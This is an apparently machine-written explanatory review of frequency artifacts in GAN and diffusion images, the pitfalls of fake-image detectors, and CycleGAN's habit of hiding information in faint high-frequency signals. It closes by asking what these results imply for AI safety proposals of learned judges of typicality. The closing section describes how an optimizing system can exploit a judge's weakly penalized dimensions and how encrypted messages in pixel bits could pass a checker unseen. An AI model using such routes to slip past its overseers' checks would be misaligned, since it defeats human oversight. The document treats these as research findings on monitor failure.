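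None of these detectors had trained on corrected images, so their low scores show only that the familiar traces had weakened. The images may still have been distinguishable from photographs. The same limitation applies to the results for the GANs that Chandrasegaran and colleagues built with natural-looking spectra. Pathak and Dufour did retrain their classifiers, which then recognized almost all the faces that the old ones had missed. This suggests that removing one set of flaws leaves others, although the remaining flaws may not have been spectral.

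### Diffusion models and a different spectral error

Diffusion models offer a broader test, because most of them train without a discriminator. Training mixes an image $x_0$ with random noise $\varepsilon$ in varying proportions:

$$x_t=\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_0+\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\varepsilon$$

The image is clean at step $t=0$ and almost all noise at the last step, often $t=1000$. A network learns to predict the noise $\varepsilon$ from the noisy image $x_t$, usually with a squared-error loss. To generate a picture, the program starts from pure noise and works back to $t=0$, removing a little of the predicted noise at each step.

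In *Towards the Detection of Diffusion Model Deepfakes* (2022), Ricker, Damm and colleagues compared five GANs with five diffusion models, all trained on the same bedroom photographs. They averaged the spectra of 10,000 images from each model. All five GANs had strong artifacts, mostly a regular grid. Four of the diffusion models had almost none, although their networks also contain upsampling layers. The fifth, a latent diffusion model, had a faint but clear grid.

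Images from the diffusion models instead had too little power towards the high end of the spectrum. Ricker and colleagues tracked the spectrum of images from one model, ADM, as it removed noise. The spectrum was closest to that of real photographs about ten steps before the end, when the images still contained visible noise. The last steps removed too much fine detail. Using more steps reduced the shortfall.

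They attributed this to the loss, which counts every step equally and so gives the last steps much less weight than a loss based on the likelihood of the data would. A single faint wave shows why those steps matter. Suppose the wave has power $S$ in the image and the noise has power 1 at every frequency. If the network mistakes the whole wave for noise, its average squared error at that frequency is

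$$\frac{\bar\alpha_t\,S}{1-\bar\alpha_t}$$

For $S=0.0001$, the error is 0.0001 when $\bar\alpha_t=0.5$, but it reaches about 1 near the end, when $1-\bar\alpha_t=0.0001$. A network can therefore ignore faint frequencies through most of the process while adding little error, even without a discriminator.

Detectors trained on GAN images did poorly on diffusion images. When up to 1% of real photographs could be labelled fake, the best detector Ricker and colleagues tested caught 99.7% of GAN images but only 25.7% of diffusion images. After they retrained the detector of Wang and colleagues on images from a diffusion model, it recognized that model's images almost perfectly, even though the familiar GAN artifact had mostly disappeared from them.

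A detector trained on all five diffusion models caught 94.26% of GAN images, while one trained on all five GANs caught 26.34% of diffusion images. Ricker and colleagues suggest that GAN images contain conspicuous artifacts of their own and fainter ones that they share with diffusion images. A detector trained on GANs would learn the conspicuous artifacts, while one trained on diffusion models would have to learn the shared ones. The shared evidence could also be an accident of the data, such as a difference in file compression, and the experiment does not distinguish between these explanations.

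In *Intriguing properties of synthetic images*, Riccardo Corvi and colleagues examined 15 generators from several families and found that all of them left artifacts. Some recent models had weaker spectral peaks, but a regular pattern usually remained in the autocorrelation, which measures how similar pixels are at each distance from one another. The power spectrum is the Fourier transform of the autocorrelation, so the two contain the same information, but a pattern can be easier to notice in one than the other.

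Some of these patterns came from the training data rather than from errors of the generator. Two diffusion models trained on bedroom photographs produced images with a grid of 8-by-8-pixel blocks, the size of the blocks that JPEG compresses separately. The training photographs had all been through JPEG compression and contained the same grid, which the models learned to reproduce. A detector that treats this grid as a sign of generation would also classify the real photographs as generated.

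### Latent diffusion and its decoder

The model with the grid in Ricker's comparison is a latent diffusion model, unlike the other four. It removes noise from a small array of learned values, called a latent, instead of from an image. During training, an autoencoder's encoder compresses images into latents. Its decoder turns a finished latent into a picture. Since the latent has far fewer positions than the picture, the decoder has to upsample, as a GAN's generator does. Stable Diffusion, a widely used text-to-image model, is a latent diffusion model.

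The positions of the peaks suggest that the decoder produces them. Corvi and colleagues compared three latent diffusion models. Two have decoders that enlarge the latent fourfold along each axis, and their spectra had peaks at multiples of one quarter. The third has a decoder that enlarges it eightfold, and its spectrum had peaks at multiples of one eighth. Repeated copying of the spectrum would put peaks at these positions. The first two models are better evidence for this, because JPEG's blocks would also put peaks at multiples of one eighth.

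The decoder was also trained with a discriminator. Ricker and colleagues describe the autoencoder in their latent diffusion model as adversarially trained, and Corvi and colleagues say the same of VQ-GAN, a related design used in other image generators. The discriminator compares reconstructed images with real ones, and the decoder learns from its gradient as well as from losses that compare each reconstruction with its original. The grid remained after this training too, even though the decoder had the correct image to learn from.

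Ricker and colleagues took the grid as support for the idea that the discriminator causes spectral errors. But the comparison does not isolate the discriminator's effect, because the two models also differ in architecture and in how they generate images. The latent model's decoder produces the whole picture in one pass, whereas a pixel-based diffusion model corrects its picture many times. A cleaner test would be to train the same decoder with and without the adversarial loss and compare the spectra.

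Not every latent diffusion model leaves a conspicuous grid in the spectrum. *DiffusionFace* (2024) averaged the spectra of 3,000 faces from each of several diffusion methods. One latent diffusion model and methods that edit existing pictures left visible artifacts. Stable Diffusion is also a latent diffusion model, but the faces it generated from text had spectra among the closest to those of real faces.

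### How much of the shift comes from the autoencoder

Inpainting lets researchers measure the decoder's contribution. The model fills in a masked part of a photograph and is supposed to leave the rest unchanged, but a latent diffusion model encodes and decodes the entire picture, which slightly changes the background. Nebioglu, Bilgiç and Popescu (2026), in *AI-Generated Image Detectors Exploit Global Artifacts*, measured the resulting shift in the background's spectrum. Encoding and decoding without diffusion reproduced 97.3% of the shift, and adding the denoising network contributed another 1.6%.

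These percentages apply to the background, which the noise-removing network was not supposed to change. In a fully generated picture, that network determines all the content and could add larger errors of its own. Still, the autoencoder alone is enough to leave a trace. One detector labelled real photographs as generated 91% of the time after they had passed through only the autoencoder.

Nebioglu and colleagues also derived why an autoencoder loses fine detail. Let $X$ be one Fourier coefficient of an image and $z$ its latent. Under squared error, the best reconstruction is the average of all images that share the latent, so the reconstructed coefficient is $\mathbb{E}[X\mid z]$. The original power splits into two parts:

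$$\mathbb{E}|X|^2=\mathbb{E}\bigl|\mathbb{E}[X\mid z]\bigr|^2+\mathbb{E}\bigl|X-\mathbb{E}[X\mid z]\bigr|^2$$

At each frequency, the original image's power is the reconstruction's power plus the power of whatever the latent did not store. If the scene contributes a power of 3 at some frequency and the camera's sensor noise contributes 1, the original has a power of 4, but a latent that stores only the scene gives a reconstruction with a power of 3. Sensor noise makes up a larger share of the power at high frequencies, so the reconstruction loses the largest share there.

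This proof covers squared error. Adding a discriminator should in principle counteract the loss of noise, because a picture without sensor noise is easy to tell from a photograph. Nebioglu and colleagues report that high frequencies are still too weak in modern autoencoders, which are trained with a mixture of squared, perceptual and adversarial losses. They attribute this partly to the perceptual loss, which compares features that are insensitive to sensor noise, and partly to the latent, which has only one position for every 8 by 8 block of pixels. The latent's low resolution does not fully explain the weakness. The decoder cannot recover the original noise, but it could generate new noise with the right spectrum, and training with a discriminator sensitive enough to missing noise would encourage this.

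### Traces of one exact decoder

A trace that all decoders shared would be more useful to a detector than one that changes with every version. *Déjà VAE* (Pandey, 2026) tested how specific the trace is. An image that has already come out of a decoder should change little when it passes through the same autoencoder again, just as rounding 37 to the nearest ten gives 40 and rounding 40 again changes nothing. A photograph should change more, and the method relies on this difference.

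To measure the change, Pandey gave the image $v$ and its copy $R(v)$ to a vision network that was not trained for this task, and compared the network's features $\phi$:

$$s(v)=-\log\bigl(1-\cos(\phi(v),\phi(R(v)))\bigr)$$

A cosine of 0.99 gives a score of 4.6 and a cosine of 0.999 gives 6.9, so a higher score means a smaller change. Each test used 200 generated images and 200 photographs of the same size, with a threshold that mislabelled 5% of the photographs. Pandey matched the sizes in two ways, by shrinking the photographs or by cropping them. The table gives the share of generated images that the score caught:

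| Generator | Exact decoder, shrunken photographs | Similar decoder, shrunken photographs | Exact decoder, cropped photographs | Similar decoder, cropped photographs |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Stable Diffusion 1.3 | 99.5% | 21.0% | 100% | 16.5% |
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 99.0% | 26.0% | 100% | 16.5% |
| Stable Diffusion 2 | 95.0% | 16.0% | 94.5% | 42.0% |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 100% | 7.0% | 100% | 30.5% |

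The similar decoders are other versions of the same autoencoder. The developers of Stable Diffusion XL distributed two versions whose weights differ only slightly. Pandey predicted that the first would match, but it caught only 7% of the images. Pandey then identified the second, which caught 100%. This match is weaker evidence than the other three because Pandey didn't predict it in advance, though the rise from 7% to 100% is hard to attribute to chance.

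Detection is less specific with cropped photographs, where one unrelated autoencoder detected 81% of the Stable Diffusion 2 images. The exact decoder was still the best of the eight in every case. The score measures a change in a vision network's features, not in the power spectrum. It therefore shows that each decoder leaves its own trace, but not that the trace is a grid or a lack of fine detail.

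No autoencoder worked well on 300 generated images sampled from a web collection, and the best caught 37%. Some of these images probably came from generators whose decoders Pandey did not have, and many had been altered by resizing and compression. In a related test, a detector trained on photographs and their autoencoder copies caught 75% of the web images whose dimensions suggested they had not been changed since generation, but only 42% of those that had almost certainly been resized.

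A similar detector, which receives the image without its copy, detected 93.7% of DALL·E 2 images when Pandey compared them with shrunken photographs and 78.3% when the photographs were cropped instead. DALL·E 2 generates pixels directly and has no such autoencoder, so the detector had evidently learned some difference besides the trace of one decoder. Images can therefore be detectable for reasons unrelated to the artifact a detector was designed to find.

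### An upturn shared across generators

In *Spectral Tail Auxiliary Learning for AI-Generated Image Detection*, Xingyi Li and colleagues looked for a spectral feature common to all generators. Neither an excess nor a lack of high-frequency power qualified, because both occurred. The feature they found is a matter of shape. The reduced spectrum of photographs kept falling up to the highest frequency, while that of generated images fell and then turned upward at the very end. They measured the upturn as

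$$\Delta=\log_{10}S(1)-\min_{\rho\ge\rho_0}\log_{10}S(\rho)$$

where $\rho$ is the frequency as a fraction of the maximum and $\rho_0$ is the start of the range examined. They found it in GANs, diffusion models, autoregressive models (which build an image piece by piece) and the output of several autoencoders.

The buildup of high frequencies at the end of the spectrum has been traced to the nonlinear operations between a network's filters. These operations create new frequencies, as in StyleGAN3, and a chain of them can carry power to ever higher frequencies if the filters in between let it pass. This explains where new high frequencies can come from, but not why they should collect at the end of the spectrum, because aliasing turns any frequency above the Nyquist frequency into a lower one.

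Photographs passed through Stable Diffusion's autoencoder had an upturn of 0.14, meaning that the power at the highest frequency was about 38% above the minimum. With random weights, the upturn was 0.06, and with the nonlinear operations removed from the trained network, it was zero. Eight other autoencoders gave similar results. Removing the nonlinear operations also spoils the rest of a trained network's output, so the zero upturn shows that the effect depends on them but not exactly how. The upturn survived JPEG compression at a quality setting of 60.

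This is the best candidate for an artifact that GANs share with their successors, but it is a small feature at the edge of the spectrum, not the grid or shallow slope that the detectors of 2019 and 2020 used. It also occurs in models with very different training objectives, which suggests that it comes from how the networks build images rather than from a particular discriminator.

Detectors do not depend heavily on the spectral upturn. A pixel-based detector trained without spectral guidance recognized most generated images, with an average accuracy of 94.2% on nine collections. Using the upturn and other spectral information to guide training raised that average to 97.0%.

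### Compression and size as false clues

A detector can be highly accurate without detecting anything a generator did. Many datasets store real photographs as JPEGs and generated images in a lossless format, and Grommelt, Weiss and colleagues (2024) showed in *Fake or JPEG?* that detectors learn this difference. They used GenImage, a large dataset in which the photographs are JPEGs of many sizes, while each generator's images are uncompressed and all the same size.

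Detectors began to label generated test images real after the images were compressed. Compression may have destroyed genuine traces of generation, so a second test used uncompressed photographs of faces, which contain no such traces. Compression also made a detector more likely to label these photographs real. The detector, trained on images from the commercial generator Midjourney, labelled 80.45% of the photographs correctly before compression, 94.84% after light compression at a quality setting of 95, and all of them at a setting of 60.

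Image size was another clue, because detectors usually resize every image to a standard size first, and the amount of resizing leaves traces. A detector trained on BigGAN's 128-pixel images did well on most photographs but poorly on small ones of about that size.

These clues don't explain all of the detectors' success. Grommelt and colleagues retrained their detectors on photographs and generated images with the same compression and similar sizes, using less than a quarter of the training images. Average accuracy across GenImage's eight generators rose from 71.68% to 82.74% for one network and from 74.09% to 85.83% for another. The false clues had kept the detectors from learning evidence that transfers better between generators.

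That evidence may not come from the generator's architecture. Grommelt and colleagues point out that Stable Diffusion was trained on a different collection of photographs than the one in GenImage, so a detector might recognize the style of the collection. Some generators also add a watermark.

The same problem affects several of the results above. The bedroom photographs in Ricker's study were JPEG files before resizing and the generated images were not, so the near-perfect accuracy of the retrained detectors may partly reflect compression. Most of the photographs Wang and colleagues used had also been compressed. Both studies randomly compressed their training images, which weakens this clue but does not remove it, because the photographs are then compressed twice and the generated images only once.

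Tests on uncompressed images avoid this. *A Bias-Free Training Paradigm for More General AI-generated Image Detection* (2024) therefore used Synthbuster, a collection that stores both real and generated images without compression. *Zero-Shot Detection of AI-Generated Images* (2024) describes a detector that learns only from real photographs, by modelling how well it can predict their pixels, and reports that its results also held when neither the real nor the generated images were compressed.

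Synthbuster instead has a problem with image size. Its photographs are more than 4,000 pixels wide, much larger than the generated images, and Pandey found that the method used to match their sizes can reverse a comparison between detectors. The detector trained on photographs and their copies caught 4.4 percentage points more generated images than another detector when Pandey shrank the photographs, but 9.7 points fewer when he cropped them. In the collection of web images, all 14,863 real pictures were 500 pixels wide, but only one of the 11,170 generated pictures was, so a program could separate the two groups almost perfectly by width alone.

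Pandey rebuilt the web collection so that size no longer indicated whether a picture was generated. The rival detector, trained on 162,000 generated images, then caught 75.8% of the generated pictures, down from 84.0%, at a threshold meant to mislabel 5% of real ones. Most of the drop came from the extra resizing and compression that the rebuilding required, and only 2.4 points came from losing the size clue. The detector uses features from a general vision network and may rely on what a picture shows as well as on how a decoder rendered it. Its success is therefore evidence that the images remain detectable, but doesn't establish that they still contain a spectral artifact.

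## How CycleGAN hides information in high frequencies

No loss rewarded the artifacts described so far. They follow from the architecture, with peaks at positions set by the upsampling steps. The image translator CycleGAN has a second loss that rewards the generator for packing extra information into its output, and the discriminator only limits what that information can look like. The resulting artifact varies from image to image because it carries this information, and training strengthens it.

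### Two losses that conflict

Zhu, Park and colleagues (2017), in *Unpaired Image-to-Image Translation using Cycle-Consistent Adversarial Networks*, designed CycleGAN for two collections of images with no known pairs, such as aerial photographs and maps. It has two generators. One, $F$, turns a photograph $x$ into a map, and the other, $G$, turns a map $y$ into a photograph. A discriminator for each collection compares the generated images with real ones. Any realistic map would satisfy the map discriminator, even a map of the wrong place, so Zhu and colleagues added a cycle-consistency loss:

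$$L_{\text{cyc}}=\mathbb{E}_x\|G(F(x))-x\|_1+\mathbb{E}_y\|F(G(y))-y\|_1$$

The bars stand for the absolute difference between pixels. This loss is low if translating a photograph into a map and back gives nearly the same photograph. It has ten times the weight of the discriminators' losses. The idea was that a map has to show the right roads and buildings for $G$ to reconstruct the photograph.

But a map leaves out roof colors and most trees. Suppose that two photographs, $x_1$ and $x_2$, differ only in such details and have the same correct map $y$. $G$ returns one picture for $y$, so by the triangle inequality

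$$\|G(y)-x_1\|_1+\|G(y)-x_2\|_1\ \ge\ \|x_1-x_2\|_1$$

If $F$ correctly translates two different aerial photographs into the same map, training cannot bring both reconstruction errors to zero, because $G$ receives the same input for both. Both errors can be zero if $F$ instead produces two slightly different maps and $G$ amplifies the difference. The discriminator also penalizes a very faint difference only slightly.

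A faint signal can carry a lot of information. A 256×256 color map has 196,608 values. Changing the last bit of a value shifts its brightness by only one level, but together these bits could store about 25 kilobytes, enough for a decent JPEG of a photograph with the same dimensions.

Zhu and colleagues noticed that reconstructions were often close to the originals even when translating between photographs and maps, although the photographs are far more varied than the maps. They did not investigate how this was possible.

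### Roof details in a plain grey area

Chu, Zhmoginov and Sandler (2017), in *CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography*, found that CycleGAN hides information about a photograph in the map it generates. (Steganography is hiding a message inside an innocent-looking one.) They trained CycleGAN on about 1,000 aerial photographs and 1,000 maps, then gave it a new photograph of a white roof with a pattern of black dots. The roof was solid grey in the generated map, yet the dots reappeared when CycleGAN turned the map back into a photograph. The same thing happened with nearly every photograph, and with other datasets. When they increased the local contrast of the generated maps, they saw a fine pattern in areas that had looked empty, which a real map lacked.

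To find out where the information was, they added random noise $z$ to the generated maps and measured how much the reconstruction changed, averaged over 50 photographs:

$$V=\mathbb{E}\,\|G(F(x)+z)-G(F(x))\|_1$$

Adding noise with a standard deviation of only 3/256, or three brightness levels, to the map did nearly the maximum damage to the reconstructed photograph. Smoother noise, correlated over two pixels or more, did very little. Saving the map as a JPEG, which stores fine detail imprecisely, destroyed the reconstruction. Most of the information about the photograph was therefore in a weak high-frequency signal, and the reconstruction depended much less on the smooth content that people see as the map.

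Chu and colleagues also edited a tree onto a grass field in two places and recorded how each edit changed the generated map. When they added both changes to the original map, $G$ generated both trees, so the changes carried the information and could be summed. Each change spread far beyond its tree's position, although the tree still appeared when they masked out the distant pixels. Adding one of the changes to a completely different image did not reliably produce a tree, so the code also depends on the rest of the picture.

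A further experiment used gradient descent to change an arbitrary map so that $G$ would output a chosen photograph. For almost any map, an invisible change was enough. The necessary change became smaller as CycleGAN trained, which means that $G$ had grown more sensitive to faint signals. The reconstruction loss trains both generators, so it falls when $F$ writes a clearer signal or when $G$ responds to a weaker one.

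### What the discriminator tolerated

A weak high-frequency signal thus let CycleGAN reconstruct the photographs from maps that still looked like maps. In a test by Zhu and colleagues, people shown a real map and a generated one picked CycleGAN's map as the real one 23.2% of the time. They almost never picked maps from the other unpaired methods.

CycleGAN's use of a hidden signal does not show that its discriminator was unable to detect it. Chu and colleagues did not report how the discriminator scored maps with and without the signal, or train a detector to find it. Zhang and colleagues' detectors recognized CycleGAN images almost perfectly, but they may have relied on the peaks that upsampling leaves in the spectrum. A discriminator may also give faint high frequencies little weight, for reasons that apply to any GAN.

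The generator could keep the hidden signal even if the discriminator confidently detected it. In CycleGAN, the generator's loss from the discriminator is $(D-1)^2$, where $D$ is the score of the generated image. If the hidden signal lowers the score from 0.5 to 0, this loss rises by 0.75. The reconstruction loss has a weight of 10, so a drop of 0.075 in the average pixel error offsets this increase. Pixel values run from −1 to 1, so that drop is less than 4% of the range.

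The result also doesn't show intent. Neither loss ruled out a hidden signal, and gradient descent adjusts the networks to lower the sum of the losses. UnHerd (2019) quoted press headlines about an AI that hid data from its creators to cheat, and compared the trick to smuggling a textbook into an exam. Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) present the case as collusion between networks in *AI Finds A Way*, a collection of 26 surprising results from machine learning. They also use it to argue that systems can exploit a badly specified objective without reinforcement learning. "Collusion" fits in the sense that the two generators share a code, but they share it because they were trained together on the same combined loss.

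### Noise and an added discriminator

A hidden signal defeats the purpose of the reconstruction loss by letting CycleGAN recover the original image from a wrong translation. In *Adversarial Self-Defense for Cycle-Consistent GANs*, Bashkirova, Usman and Saenko (2019) trained CycleGAN to turn scenes from a driving game into segmentation maps, in which each color stands for a type of object. In one case, CycleGAN labelled a car as part building and part tree, and still reconstructed the car perfectly.

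Bashkirova and colleagues tried two remedies. One adds weak random noise to the generated map before reconstruction, so that a faint signal no longer gets through. The other is a "guess" discriminator, which receives a photograph and its reconstruction in random order and learns to tell which is which. They reasoned that the ordinary discriminator has a harder task because it never receives a real and a generated image of the same content.

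To measure the dependence on hidden information, they replaced every color in the generated map with the nearest color that real maps use, then recorded how much the reconstruction error grew. They also measured how sensitive the reconstruction was to noise. For both measures in the table, lower is better. The last column gives the accuracy of the generated maps, averaged over the types of object:

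| Images and method | Added error after color replacement | Sensitivity to noise | Map accuracy |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Driving game, CycleGAN | 27.4 | 446.9 | 22.6% |
| Driving game, with noise | 9.2 | 94.2 | 24.0% |
| Driving game, with guess discriminator | 11.4 | 212.6 | 23.7% |
| Aerial photographs, CycleGAN | 21.8 | 251.2 | 23.3% |
| Aerial photographs, with noise | 12.3 | 222.2 | 24.2% |
| Aerial photographs, with guess discriminator | 7.5 | 235.4 | 24.1% |

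Both remedies made the reconstructions depend less on hidden information, but the maps became only slightly more accurate. A network trained on matching pairs reached 40.4% on the game and 30.1% on the aerial photographs, so most of the errors had other causes. With the guess discriminator, the maps still contained some hidden road markings.

The guess discriminator's benefit is hard to separate from the effect of a lower weight on the reconstruction loss. That weight was 10 in ordinary CycleGAN but between 1 and 2 in the versions with the guess discriminator, which reduces the incentive to hide information. The guess discriminator also receives the reconstruction, not the map that carries the signal, so a perfect reconstruction from hidden information would pass. Bashkirova and colleagues tried lower weights without a remedy on the driving game and describe the translations as unreliable,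 but they give no scores. The noise remedy on aerial photographs kept the weight of 10, so a lower weight can't explain its improvement from 21.8 to 12.3.

They also tested a task in which both sides contain the same amount of information, translating between two computer-rendered actors who perform the same movements against the same background. CycleGAN was again sensitive to noise, though far less than in the other tasks, with a score of 6.5. Training with noise reduced the score to 1.1 and the squared error of the translation from 32.5 to 22.2. CycleGAN can therefore hide a signal even when the target image has room for all the information in the input, perhaps because a faint copy of the input is easier to learn than a correct translation.

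### Removing high frequencies before reconstruction

CycleGAN also hid information when generating microscope images. In *Focus on Content not Noise*, Utz, Weise and colleagues (2023) used it to turn drawings of ellipses into realistic pictures of cell nuclei, which could then train a network to outline nuclei in real pictures. In an extreme case, the generated picture showed only one nucleus, although it had room for all of them, yet CycleGAN reconstructed the entire drawing from it almost perfectly. Utz and colleagues suggest that a missing nucleus hardly makes a picture less realistic, so the discriminator does little to prevent it.

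Their remedy applies a cosine transform to each generated image, sets the highest 50% of the frequencies to zero and transforms the result back before reconstruction. Training therefore no longer rewards the generator for hiding information in those frequencies. The discriminator still receives the unfiltered image and is no stricter than before.

They compared it with a network that removes noise from the generated images and with the addition of random noise, which Löhdefink and Fingscheidt (2022), in *Improving Performance of Semantic Segmentation CycleGANs by Noise Injection*, had used on driving scenes. For each method, they trained an outlining network on the generated pictures and the drawings reconstructed from them, then tested it on real pictures. Precision is the share of its outlines that match a real nucleus, recall is the share of real nuclei that it finds, and F1 combines the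 two. The figures are averages over three runs:

| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 | F1, stricter matching |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Original CycleGAN | 74.3% | 63.7% | 68.6% | 43.3% |
| High frequencies removed | 94.0% | 61.1% | 74.0% | 67.4% |
| Denoising network | 92.3% | 62.8% | 74.7% | 62.4% |
| Random noise | 87.0% | 39.8% | 50.3% | 44.5% |

The gain was in precision, because the outlining network had previously learned from outlines with nothing inside them. The original CycleGAN's reconstructed drawings contained nuclei that were missing from the pictures. The filter and the denoising network performed about equally under the looser matching rule, but some nuclei remained hidden with the denoising network. Random noise made training unstable, and its F1 had a standard deviation of 37 points across runs. On a second, more uniform collection, which had less hidden information,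 the filter raised F1 only from 92.1% to 94.1%.

Even with the filter, some nuclei in the pictures differed from those in the original drawings. But the reconstructed drawings now showed the same nuclei as the pictures, which is what the outlining network needed.

### Giving fine detail another route

Damaging the hidden signal doesn't always work. *High-Fidelity and Arbitrary Face Editing* (Gao et al., 2021) studied StarGAN, a face editor that also trains with a cycle-consistency loss. When StarGAN added glasses to a face, wrinkles and moles disappeared, but they came back when it removed the glasses. When the second edit was a different one, the result still tended to look like the original photograph, as though the generator had used the hidden copy to restore the original instead of making the requested edit.

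In tests, flipping, rotating, blurring and recoloring the images between the two steps did not stop the network from hiding information. Adding noise helped somewhat but removed fine detail. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2024) are more optimistic about simple measures in *StegoGAN*, which lists blurring, compression and noise as ways to prevent the effect. Whether blurring is enough may depend on the task, since a network can learn to hide information in coarser patterns.

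Gao and colleagues' own solution passes the high-frequency wavelet components of the input's features directly to the generator's later layers, so the generator doesn't have to recreate them. It also adds a discriminator that receives only the image's high-frequency wavelet components. To measure the effect, they passed a face through the network twice without requesting any edit and compared the two outputs, which should be identical if the second pass has no hidden detail to restore. The average difference was 0.021 for the complete method, 0.049 without the direct route and 0.057 without the extra discriminator, so a discriminator can help with high frequencies if it receives them separately. However, the difference also reflects other kinds of damage, because it was highest (0.122) for the version with noise.

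Chu and colleagues suggested giving the map a fourth channel to store the missing information openly. StegoGAN does something similar inside the network. A small added network marks the features with no counterpart in the other kind of image and sends them directly to the generator that does the reconstruction, bypassing the generated image. Weak noise added to the generated image makes a hidden signal less likely.

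Wu and colleagues mainly wanted to stop image-translation models from adding content that isn't in the input image. For example, if the training maps contain place names, CycleGAN adds meaningless names to the maps it makes from photographs. On brain scans, StegoGAN reduced the share of pixels that falsely showed a tumor from 21.9 to 1.1 per 10,000. These tests didn't measure how much information remained hidden in the images.

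StegoGAN penalizes the amount of information that bypasses the image. When Wu and colleagues removed this penalty, the FID on aerial maps rose from 77.3 to 271.1. They explain that without it, the network can send everything through the bypass, which interferes with learning the translation.

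## What the blind spots imply for learned judges of typicality

CycleGAN's hidden signals and the spectral artifacts both persisted even though a discriminator was learning to tell generated images from real ones. Some AI safety researchers have considered giving a similar task to a learned judge of typicality, a model trained to recognize what is ordinary. When an AI system searched for a way to reach its goal, the judge would reject solutions that differ too much from ordinary ones. The GAN experiments involved images and sound, not plans, so any conclusion about such judges is an inference.

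### Conservative concepts

*Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, 2016) describes the problem behind the proposal, which is that a system optimizing a goal often arrives at a strange edge case. The paper quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell's observation that when an objective depends on only some of the variables, optimization often pushes the others to extreme values. If people care about one of those variables, the result can be very bad.

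In Taylor and colleagues' main example, a system learns what a screwdriver is from detailed scans of 10,000 screwdrivers and 10,000 other objects, and then has to make one. They would prefer a fairly average screwdriver, but an extremely small one may be the cheapest to produce, and the simplest rule that separates the two sets of scans may well count it as a screwdriver. The concept can also be too narrow. If it covered only the 10,000 scanned screwdrivers, nothing the system made would count as a screwdriver, because it could not copy any of them exactly.

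A conservative concept is a simple rule that admits as little as possible. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-wrote the paper, illustrates this with numbers in *Conservative concept boundary*, a page on Arbital, a website for explanatory articles. In his example, 3, 5, 13 and 19 belong to a concept and 4, 14 and 28 do not. "All odd numbers" fits these examples, but it also admits −1 and $9^{999}$. "Odd numbers from 3 to 19" admits only nine numbers, and "primes from 3 to 19" only seven. A list of the four known members admits nothing new.

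The hope is that nobody would have to foresee every danger. If a system has seen five burritos and five other objects, the simplest rule that separates them need not exclude poisoned burritos. Adding a burrito with botulinum toxin as a negative example might teach the system to avoid botulinum but not ricin. A rule that stays close to the five safe burritos might exclude both poisons, even though nobody had listed either.

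Yudkowsky applies the same idea to plans. A conservative plan for making a burrito would involve buying the ingredients and cooking them rather than building nanomachines to assemble one. If an unusual step seemed necessary, the system could flag it for a person to check. He also argues that the concept should cover the burrito itself rather than its picture, because a poisoned burrito can look the same as a safe one. He presents conservatism as one safety measure among several and warns that a powerful search may find a dangerous option that is still classified as ordinary under the rule.

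### What the proposal's sources say about adversarial training

Taylor and colleagues considered training the judge as in a GAN, with an "actor" that makes objects and a "critic" that learns to tell them from real examples. They worried that the critic would be too good, because a system may be much better at telling objects apart than at making them precisely. If the actor lacks the exact shades of paint on the original screwdrivers, for example, the critic can recognize everything the actor makes as fake.

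A separate discussion of imitating humans covers the case of a critic that is too weak. One system answers questions, and another, the critic, learns to tell those answers from a person's. If the critic can recognize bad grammar but not wrong content, the first system learns only to write grammatical answers.

GANs later showed signs of both problems. Discriminators trained from scratch sometimes learned to separate a frozen generator's images from photographs perfectly within 50 training steps. But when Schwarz and colleagues optimized pixels directly against a discriminator, its scores became nearly neutral while faint frequencies were still wrong.

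Adversarial training can also mean training a classifier on adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to mislead it. Taylor and colleagues were sceptical that this would produce a reliable judge, because many models trained on a large number of adversarial examples still have others. A comment on the Arbital page, however, suggests that such training may lead to more conservative concepts. Another comment proposes a loss that weights the false-positive rate 100 times as heavily as the false-negative rate and favours simple rules. But training can measure false positives only on the negative examples it has, so the heavier penalty would not necessarily exclude a poison missing from those examples.

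Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, doubted that conservative concepts needed separate work. In a comment on the page, Christiano (2016) said he felt "hopeless" if the system has to extend the concept of a burrito to new cases in the way people intended. But if a burrito is whatever an actual evaluation process would accept, given enough time, he argued that a system able to learn the concept "definitely a burrito" would use it anyway, because making definite burritos earns the reward.

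The evaluator then has to be good enough. Yudkowsky asked whether Christiano was assuming an evaluator that the system could neither interfere with nor fool with a poison unknown to its builders. Christiano answered that the key question was how powerful the evaluator had to be, and he thought it probably needed to be only modestly more powerful than the system it judged. If it checks 1% of the outputs, it can use 50 times as much computation on each as the system used to produce it, and this increases total computation by only half.

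GANs suggest that a learned judge of typicality needs more than computing power. Frequency artifacts persisted through training against discriminators with millions of parameters, although far smaller classifiers could detect them. Making the judge larger may not help if its score hardly depends on the feature that is wrong.

### What a judge's approval covers

The pessimistic interpretation is that a judge's approval is evidence only about the differences it penalizes. A simple calculation shows how a search can exploit this. Let $u$ and $v$ measure how far a solution departs from normal in two respects, and suppose that the judge accepts it if

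$$100u^2+0.01v^2\le 1$$

The judge penalizes both departures, but $v$ much less than $u$. Suppose both are equally useful to the system, so that it maximizes $u+v$. The best solution that the judge accepts has $u\approx0.001$ and $v\approx10$. Almost all of the departure is in $v$, which the judge penalizes weakly, as in Russell's warning about extreme values.

The GAN results make this more than a theoretical concern. The discriminator adapted to the generator throughout training, but the images still had a systematic error in a basic statistic. If this can happen with photographs, larger and more complicated differences could persist between ordinary plans and the plans a system learns to make.

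In theory, a discriminator's blind spots can be much worse than missed frequency artifacts. *Minimax Optimality (Probably) Doesn't Imply Distribution Learning for GANs* (2022) constructs a generator that fools every discriminator in a broad class of networks of limited size, even though its output distribution is far from the true one. It turns $m$ random bits into a longer string of $d$ bits, while the true distribution gives all $2^d$ strings the same probability. With $m=100$ and $d=200$, such a generator could produce fewer than one in $10^{30}$ of the possible strings. Assuming that certain cryptographic pseudorandom generators are secure, the paper proves that such a GAN generator can exist, but not that training would find it.

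In a related example from Taylor and colleagues, one system draws pictures of cats, and another checks that the lowest-order bits of the pixels contain no messages for a third party. If the first system encrypts its messages with the third party's public key, the checker has no effective way to tell them from random bits, even if it is the more intelligent system. The spectral artifacts are a different kind of failure, because they were easy to find once researchers measured the spectrum.

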